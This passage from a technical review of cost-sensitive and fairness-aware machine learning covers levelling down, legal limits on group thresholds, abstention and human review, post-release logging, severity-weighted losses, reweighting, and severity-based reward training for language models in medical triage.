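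Software does this because developers usually set it to make the groups equal while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing the least certain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the guides to two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap closed partly because results got worse for the group that had been doing better. Readers of the usual reports would not have seen this, since those reports give only the difference between the groups and not each group's rate.

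Levelling down has some defenders. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences while the state's courts considered same-sex marriage, which gay and lesbian residents saw as support. They also accept that an advantaged group may have to lose something when a resource is scarce, as with college sports budgets. But finding one patient's cancer doesn't normally require missing another's. If a hospital has too few scanners or urgent beds, though, giving one patient priority can make another wait longer.

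Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 90% of cancers, and to improve results for any group that falls short. This is like the caps on severe errors described earlier. It usually reduces accuracy more than levelling down does, and it can require extra money for follow-up tests.

A minimum standard would solve only half of the diabetes problem. Under a rule of missing no more than 0.7% of cases in any group, the threshold for white patients would fall to 0.9% and the threshold for Asian patients could stay at 1.5%. Asian patients would lose nothing, but some white patients would still have tests that weren't worth having. The rule makes sense only if the minimum reflects how bad it is to miss a case.

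### Legal limits

US courts often apply heightened scrutiny when a public body explicitly uses race, a standard that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call notoriously difficult to satisfy. This makes it harder both to add race to a model and to set race-specific thresholds. US courts have been more tolerant of levelling down. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of opening them to Black residents. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider EU law much more complex on this point, because it aims at real equality of opportunity and not only equal treatment.

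*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the UK's Equality Act 2010. Treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is direct discrimination. Apart from narrow exceptions, a good motive cannot justify it, so an openly race-based threshold would be risky. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A single threshold could fail that test if the score understates one group's risk, and it would be harder to defend if the developer could have fixed the score.

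UK public bodies also have a duty to look for bias, and they can breach it even if no one proves that their software is biased. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex.

### Which cases to send to a person

Software can abstain, which means leaving a case to a person. Developers usually have it abstain when it is least confident, but confidence doesn't measure how severe a mistake would be. The patient in the triage example has a 60% chance of being low priority and an expected cost of 1.1 under the best rating. Another patient might have a 55% chance of being low priority, a 45% chance of being moderate and no chance of being urgent. The software is less confident about the second patient, but the expected cost of the best rating is only 0.55. If a review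 costs 0.8, counting staff time, delay and the reviewer's own likely mistakes, only the first patient's case should go to a reviewer.

Abstaining can also widen gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets in which a misleading clue often went with the right answer. On a dataset of sentence pairs, when the model skipped the half of the cases it was least sure about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more, because in that group the model was most confident when it was wrong.

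This could lead to severe mistakes in reading chest X-rays, for example. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs by inserting a tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then give a confident negative result for patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be untreated. In the experiment, abstaining more often did not reliably help the worst-served group, but it did help every group when the models had first been trained to be about equally accurate for all of them.

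*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts how pupils will answer questions and abstains in about 20% of cases. The software abstained at similar rates for every gender category (19–22%), but more often for older pupils, with rates of 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11.

The system in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) sends each skin image to a clinician or to one of two models, each built for a different group of patients. In one test, about 15% of all images went to the wrong group's model and 35% to the right one. The misrouting did limited harm because each model also worked adequately for the other group.

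### Reviewers' mistakes and the cost of waiting

Human review helps only if people do better than the software on the cases they get. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that the choice of cases can make reviewers perform worse. They first tested three abstention methods on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the software abstained on 10% of all images, it abstained on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. People then check many of the most dangerous cases, which seems desirable.

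The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into two kinds. Those who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than people who saw an even mix. The most likely explanation is that people expect variety and start to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. If radiologists reacted the same way, they would begin to call some collapsed lungs healthy. But the volunteers were not experts and had nothing at stake, and earlier research on airport screening and mammograms found the opposite problem, with people missing whatever was rare.

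Reviewers can be biased too. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most people who overruled an algorithm did no better than chance or favoured people who were already advantaged. A few were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

Sargeant and colleagues would rather show reviewers uncertain predictions with a warning flag than withhold them. Everyone then goes through the same process, and reviewers don't lose predictions that may still be useful. They think this is easier to defend legally, but say there is little evidence on whether it leads to better decisions. A reviewer might ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to refuse.

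Telling reviewers how fair an AI's predictions are may help them make fairer decisions. In an experiment on parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), some participants received explanations of how fair the AI's predictions were. The explanations reduced the gaps in accuracy and false positive rates by race and by sex. They also reduced the gap in false negative rates by sex, but had no detectable effect on that gap by race.

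Waiting for a reviewer is itself a harm. Applicants with thin credit histories are more likely to get uncertain scores, so they wait longer for a loan even if the bank eventually approves it. Suppose each delay counts as a loss of 0.5, and 10% of one group and 30% of another go to review. Delay alone adds 0.05 to the first group's average loss and 0.15 to the second's. An audit that counted only wrong final decisions would miss this. In an emergency department, the wait can turn a correct decision into a severe mistake, so staff should treat a patient as urgent until the reviewer has decided.

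### What to log after release

After release, an evaluator can find severe mistakes by group only if the institution has kept the right records.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Predicted risks, threshold and software version | Whether a group's true risk near the threshold is higher than predicted |
| Whether the case went to review, and how long it took | Delays that fall mainly on one group |
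| The reviewer's decision and reasons | Overrides that disadvantage one group, or reviewers who approve everything |
| What happened later, including to people the system didn't flag | Misses, and how much harm they did |
| The person's group, stored securely and apart from the decision screen | Whether any of these problems differs between groups |

Sargeant and colleagues think the best protection against rubber-stamping is probably to make reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software. Since 2025, UK law has required fewer safeguards for decisions with "meaningful human involvement", which gives companies a motive to add a reviewer who changes nothing. The log will show if reviewers agree with 99.9% of flagged predictions after a few seconds each.

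Misses are the hardest mistakes to log because nothing happens at the time. A hospital can look for patients who returned within a few days or died elsewhere. It should also have staff check a random sample of the cases the software was confident about, since abstention doesn't catch mistakes in those.

The hospital can use the log to spot a problem before many patients come to harm. If 1,000 patients in one group had an average predicted risk of 2%, about 20 of them should have the disease. If 40 do, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital should correct the scores or lower the threshold without waiting for a statistically significant difference in deaths. Before release, it should also decide who investigates each critical mistake, and how many such mistakes in any one group would make it stop using the software for that kind of case.

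## Training models to avoid the more severe mistakes

New training can change a model's predictions, whereas a new threshold changes what an institution does with them. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the right answers in the training data. To make severe mistakes less common, developers can choose a loss that rises most for those mistakes.

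### Five ways to score one prediction

The usual loss for a model that chooses between classes is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −log(probability given to the true class)

Cross-entropy loss is 0 if the model is certain of the right answer, 0.69 if it gives that answer a 50% chance and 2.3 if it gives it 10%. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. Suppose two triage models assess a patient who is actually urgent. Both give "urgent" a 50% chance. Model A gives "moderate" 40% and "low" 10%, while model B gives "moderate" 10% and "low" 40%. Model B gives the more dangerous mistake four times the probability that model A does, but both have a loss of 0.69.

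**Weights by true class** multiply the loss by a number that depends on the right answer, such as 10 for urgent patients and 1 for everyone else. Training then gives more weight to recognising urgent patients. But the weight multiplies both models' losses by 10, so it doesn't favour A over B.

**A full cost matrix** gives a different cost to each wrong answer:

expected cost = Σ (probability given to each class) × (cost of choosing it for this patient)

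The hospital's costs from the last section are 5 for rating an urgent patient moderate and 20 for rating one low. With these costs, model A's expected cost is 4 and model B's is 8.5.

**A loss for ordered levels** can add up a separate cross-entropy for each boundary on the scale. Here the two boundaries are whether the patient is urgent and whether the patient is at least moderate. Both models give a 50% chance that the patient is urgent, but A gives a 90% chance that the patient is at least moderate and B gives 60%, so B has the higher total loss. The developer can also give some boundaries more weight than others.

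**A loss based on a tree of classes** treats a prediction as a series of choices, from broad branches to narrow ones:

tree loss = −Σ weight × log(probability of the right branch, given the branch above it)

Suppose "urgent" and "moderate" belong to a branch called "needs prompt care". Model A gives that branch a 90% probability, and 56% of that goes to "urgent". Model B gives the branch 60%, and 83% of that goes to "urgent". If both steps have a weight of 1, the total loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Halving the weight of the lower step penalizes choosing the wrong branch more than choosing the wrong class within the right branch.

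| Loss for an urgent patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted by true class (×10) | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Expected cost | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Ordered levels | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Tree, lower step at half weight | 0.40 | 0.60 |

### When to change the loss instead of the threshold

For a yes-or-no decision, class weights often do the same job as a new threshold. If people with the condition get a weight of *w*, and a well-fitted model would otherwise predict a risk of *p*, it will now predict:

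weighted prediction = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With a weight of 9, the model predicts 50% for a patient whose real risk is 10%. Acting on predictions above 50% from the weighted model is then the same as acting on predictions above 10% from the original one. But a doctor can no longer read the prediction as the patient's risk. If a hospital forgot about the weights and also lowered the threshold to 10%, it would count the harm of a miss twice and act on everyone with a real risk above 1.2%.

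Training a model to minimize the expected harm from its mistakes distorts its probabilities even more. If patients have a 20% risk and a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is the better decision, and the average loss keeps falling until the model predicts a 100% risk for all of them.

Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues at U.S. Bank (2026), in *From Prediction to Decision*, limited this distortion by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. They tested the method on simulated card payments, about 0.11% of them fraudulent. The cost of a mistake depended on the size of the payment. Their method achieved 76% of the possible gain, compared with 70% for an ordinary model with the best threshold, a difference of roughly $12 per 1,000 payments. The improvement appeared in all ten training runs. Standard remedies for rare classes, including class weights and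 oversampling, did far worse because they made the model block too many legitimate payments.

Training with a new loss can work better than changing the threshold, but not always by much. It can help most when a model is too simple to fit everyone well, because the severity of different mistakes then determines where the model should be accurate. It can also help when a model doesn't produce probabilities, or when it has to choose what information to collect before giving an answer.

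*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) found that training on costs brought inconsistent benefits across text, images and health records. The paper cites research by Byrd and Lipton that may explain why. When a large network can separate its training classes perfectly, the effect of weighting training examples fades as training continues.

Kang and Mussmann set some of their weights by how strongly human raters agreed, so that a mistake about a clear case counted more than one about a borderline case. On a set of online comments, a model's error rate was 5.3% but its weighted error was 1.8%. Weighting by agreement is reasonable if disagreement means that a comment is ambiguous, but not if a majority has outvoted the few raters who recognise a slur.

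### Fewer severe mistakes, or more mild ones?

In image recognition, researchers have mostly used trees of classes to measure how severe a mistake is. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) observed that the best ImageNet models made far fewer mistakes than earlier models, but that their mistakes were about as severe. They measured severity by how far up the tree one has to go to find a branch that contains both the right and wrong answers.

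They proposed two remedies. One was the tree loss above, with less weight on the finer distinctions. The other, soft labels, replaces the single right answer in training with a spread of probability, so that a picture of an oak might count as mostly oak and partly pine. They tried both on 608 kinds of object from ImageNet and on 1,010 species. These are some of the results for ImageNet:

| Training method | Error rate | Severity per mistake | Severity per image |
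|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Tree loss, strong setting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, strong setting | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

With the tree loss, average severity per mistake fell, but average severity per image, which counts a correct answer as zero, rose because the model made 5.7 more mistakes per 100 images. If the original mistakes had stayed the same, the added ones would have had an average severity of about 4.4, low enough to bring down the average per mistake.

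Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, counted mistakes at each level of severity. They found that the models trained on trees made about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary model, and many more mild ones. The extra mild mistakes largely explained these models' better scores, through the same dilution that affects mean severity per error.

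Bertinetto and colleagues had also reported gentler settings that slightly reduced severity on the species pictures without adding mistakes. That advantage disappeared when Karthik and colleagues processed the pictures differently and got a better ordinary model. Soft labels, at a setting that had earlier looked slightly better than cross-entropy, had an error rate of 41.8%. The new ordinary model's error rate was 40.4%, and its severity per image was also slightly lower.

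Some of the new methods also made calibration worse. On ImageNet, the ordinary model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. With the strongest soft labels, the difference was 57 points, and a standard correction only reduced it to 11. This is expected, because soft labels train a model to spread its probability even when the answer is clear. The tree loss harmed calibration much less.

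Karthik and colleagues proposed leaving training unchanged and applying the expected-cost rule to the finished model's predictions, with distance in the tree as the cost. Suppose a model gives a picture a 40% chance of being a rose, 35% of being a bus and 25% of being a car. Confusing a bus with a car costs 1, and confusing either with a rose costs 2. The expected cost is 1.2 for "rose" and 1.05 for "bus", so the rule picks "bus".

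Karthik and colleagues proved that when costs come from a tree, the correction can never change the model's first choice if the model gives that choice more than a 50% chance. Modern networks are often that confident, so the correction made mistaken first choices only marginally less severe. It improved the order of the alternatives much more, which matters when a person sees the top five suggestions.

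Later research has made more progress through training. In *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022), Garg, Sani and Anand trained classifiers for every level of the tree together and required their answers to be consistent. They report that this made mistakes less severe without raising the error rate, and that adding Karthik and colleagues' correction almost always helped further. In *H²EDL* (2026), 46.2% of a new model's mistakes about aircraft named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary model. The two models were about equally accurate, so dilution can't explain the improvement.

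*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) still uses the old measure, which calculates severity only over wrong answers, so readers also need the error rate or the severity per image to interpret its scores.

### Why distance in a tree isn't harm

Trees are popular because they already exist. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2022) describes similarity of meaning as a stand-in for penalties set by people, which become unwieldy as the number of possible mistakes grows. It often works. For example, a home robot that mistakes a phone for a plate may put it in the dishwasher, which is worse than mistaking a place mat for a plate.

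But similarity is a poor measure of severity for some of the mistakes that matter most to people. Humans and gorillas belong to the same biological family, so on a tree of species, labelling a person a gorilla is a milder mistake than labelling them a frog, even though "gorilla" may be the most harmful label a model could give a Black person.

Tree distance is also usually the same in both directions, so calling a melanoma benign counts as much as calling a benign mole a melanoma, even though the first mistake can be fatal and the second may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) lets an evaluator weight branches differently, which helps if some distinctions matter more than others. But its score based on the lowest shared branch is still the same in both directions.

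A developer could build a tree based on harm instead of similarity, but it might be hard for a model to learn. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in their tree, their methods did much worse at keeping mistakes close in the tree. They concluded that the tree has to fit the visual similarities in the data. A tree based on harm often won't fit them, since a dangerous mole can look much like a harmless one.

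A cost matrix applied after training avoids this difficulty. It also isn't subject to the 50% limit, because its costs needn't come from a tree. In the last section's triage example, the model gave a patient a 60% chance of being low priority, but the hospital's costs still changed the rating to moderate.

### Putting groups into the loss

None of these losses compares groups of people. A developer can add a penalty for unequal treatment:

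total loss = average cost + λ × gap between groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how much extra cost the developer will accept to narrow the gap. The developer can instead set a constraint, minimising cost while keeping the gap below a fixed limit. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a constraint can be rewritten as a penalty with a suitable λ. The best fair rule is then a threshold that varies from case to case. If the model can't use a person's group, the threshold depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group, given their other details.

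Developers can also turn a group-level penalty into penalties for individual cases. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts which patients will develop kidney failure. The group-level penalty grows when the model finds a smaller share of the real cases in a minority group than among white patients, the reference group.

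In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 patients in a minority group develop kidney failure, as do 500 patients in a reference group. With a penalty weight of 0.05, each real case in the minority group counts 1.5 times as much in training as before, while each real case in the reference group counts 0.9 times as much. Ordinary software can then train the model using these weights. Because real cases in the reference group count less than before, some of the improvement may come from levelling down.

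The real data covered 67,901 patients, of whom 2,817 developed kidney failure. Without a penalty, the model found 38% of these cases. On average, the share it found was 7 percentage points lower in the three minority groups than among white patients. Penalties reduced the average shortfall to 1 point with almost no loss of accuracy, and eliminated it for Black and Hispanic non-white patients. For Asian patients, who were the smallest group, with about 100 cases of kidney failure, it fell only from 15 points to 10.

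Some settings that targeted the largest shortfall in any group cut the shortfall for Asian patients to between 2 and 4 points, but the model then found only 27% to 32% of all cases. One of the Fairlearn methods that the researchers tried for comparison removed every shortfall but found just 14% of cases, so a hospital that looked only at shortfalls would choose a model that missed most cases.

A third approach minimises the loss of the worst-off group, so the model gains nothing from levelling down:

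loss to minimise = the largest average loss in any group

Training raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss, which depends on how loss is measured. Groups A and B in the running example had the same error rate, so training on error counts would prioritize neither, but training on severity-weighted loss would concentrate on B. Giving more weight to the worst-off group can waste effort if its cases are simply hard to predict, and can fit noise if the group is small.

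### A credit experiment from November 2026

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, weighted some mistakes more heavily than others and added a fairness penalty. They used records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and compared borrowers under 25 with everyone else. The model could not use age when making predictions, but the penalty used it during training.

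The main model was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes instead of predicting a risk. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, it missed every defaulter. Counting a missed defaulter as four times as bad as a false alarm reduced the share of defaulters it missed to 64%. But this weighting did not bring the two age groups closer together. The share of actual defaulters that the model flagged differed between the groups by 12.7 percentage points, a difference known as the equal-opportunity gap.

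| Strength of the fairness term | Equal-opportunity gap | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unequal costs only) | 0.127 | 0.0401 |
| 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0399 |
| 2 | 0.489 | Higher |

At the best setting, the gap almost vanished and the cost hardly changed. The model was still useful, since flagging nobody would have resulted in a cost of about 0.053. But too strong a fairness term made the gap nearly four times its initial size. The fairness term's effect on the model kept growing with its strength, while the accuracy term's effect was limited and, beyond a certain point, could no longer counterbalance it. A second kind of model, logistic regression, gave a similar result, with a gap of 0.005 at its best setting.

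The near-zero gap is less precise than it looks. Only about 217 of the defaulters were under 25, so the original gap corresponds to about 28 people, and chance could easily shift the result by several percentage points. Song and colleagues also chose the best setting using the same predictions they used to measure the gap.

The equal-opportunity gap also concerns the mistake that hurts the lender most, which is missing a borrower who will default. The fairness term raised younger borrowers' scores, so the original model had probably missed a larger share of the defaulters among them than among older borrowers. Flagging more of those young defaulters protects the bank and may spare some of them a debt they can't repay. But higher scores could also lead the bank to refuse more young people who would have repaid, and the gap doesn't count those refusals. An evaluator concerned with applicants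 should also compare false positive rates.

### When reweighting moves mistakes onto a smaller group

The November 2026 simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, mentioned earlier, also show why reweighting shifts mistakes between groups. The method gives each training record a weight that makes the condition look equally common in every group:

weight = share of records expected if group and condition were unrelated / actual share

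In one simulated population, a minority made up 20% of the people and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority, so the overall base rate was 10.7%. Majority members with the condition each got a weight of about 1.07, and minority members with the condition each got about 0.79, which in effect discarded about a fifth of the minority's real cases.

Across 3,000 simulated datasets, the minority's average false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The majority's rate fell by only about two points. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but roughly three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more people in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

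Reweighting harms small groups most because it pulls every group's predicted risk towards the overall base rate, which is close to that of the largest group. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2 points. In all six kinds of model in the study, the increase was larger for a minority than for a majority. Reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points in one of them, a decision tree, which had almost no gap before.

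The simulations assume that the records are accurate, and the researchers warn that the conclusion can reverse if the records are wrong. For example, if doctors screen mothers from minority groups less often for postpartum depression, the records will miss more of their cases, and the condition may look rarer among them than it is. Reweighting would then raise their predicted risk, which could correct part of the error. In simulations where the minority had the lower base rate, reweighting cut its false negative rate by 11 points.

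Reweighting can be unsafe even when a group's cases are undercounted. If the group's recorded base rate is higher than average despite the missing cases, reweighting will lower predictions that were already too low. A hospital therefore needs to know how complete each group's records are before it chooses this method.

### Severity in the training of language models

Before retraining a language model, a developer should find out why it makes severe mistakes. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, separates two causes. A model may fail to recognise an emergency, or it may recognise the danger but misjudge how to weigh a missed emergency against a needless referral. The first problem requires better diagnosis, while the second may need only a different threshold for referral or an explicit statement of how much harm each error does.

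Many developers now train language models with rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can reflect how severe a mistake is. In *MamaReason* (2026), a triage answer earns 1 for the correct level and 0.3 for a level that is one step too urgent, but loses 1 for calling an emergency routine. *RadHiera* (2025) gives critical conditions such as a collapsed lung more weight when scoring the conclusions of radiology reports.

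*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses a more detailed list of penalties. A model loses 3 points for something medically dangerous for the patient, 2 for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for underrating the severity of a case. Only the largest penalty in each of two sets counts, so that related failures aren't punished twice. The drawback is that once an answer has received the largest penalty in a set, further mistakes in that set add no penalty.

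Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of severity weights in *Beyond Information Seeking*. They trained a small language model to choose which question to ask a patient next, while a separate program made the diagnosis. One version learned to ask the question that would most reduce uncertainty, and another the question that would most reduce the expected harm of a wrong diagnosis. In the second version, the most serious diseases counted three times as much as the mildest.

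The second version missed 4.6% of serious conditions, compared with 6.5% for the first, and overall accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.2%. It asked only 0.14 more questions per patient. A third version, trained the same way but with all wrong diagnoses weighted equally, missed 6.9% of serious conditions, so the improvement came from the severity weights. Unlike the early tree methods, this method reduced severe mistakes without adding mild ones, because it gave the diagnostic program better information.

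The test was small and artificial, with 1,000 simulated patients and nine diseases, and in one of three training runs the reduction in serious misses could have been due to chance. The weights depended only on the disease the patient really had, so mistaking a heart attack for a panic attack would carry the same penalty as mistaking it for another heart condition that also needs an ambulance.

Li and colleagues compared training methods but not groups of patients. *EQPO* (2025), which did compare groups, gave under-represented patients more influence in the reward training of models that read medical images, and reduced the largest gap in F1 between groups by 42.7%. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases found, but it doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is.

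No published study appears to have tested whether penalizing severe errors more heavily when training a language model narrows the gap in severe errors between groups. The penalties could even widen that gap. If a woman's heart attack is labeled as anxiety in the training data, the model is fully rewarded for sending her home, and a heavier penalty for missed heart attacks does not apply to her case. A developer could check this by training the same model with and without the penalties, then comparing each group's severe-error rate on patients whose later condition is known.
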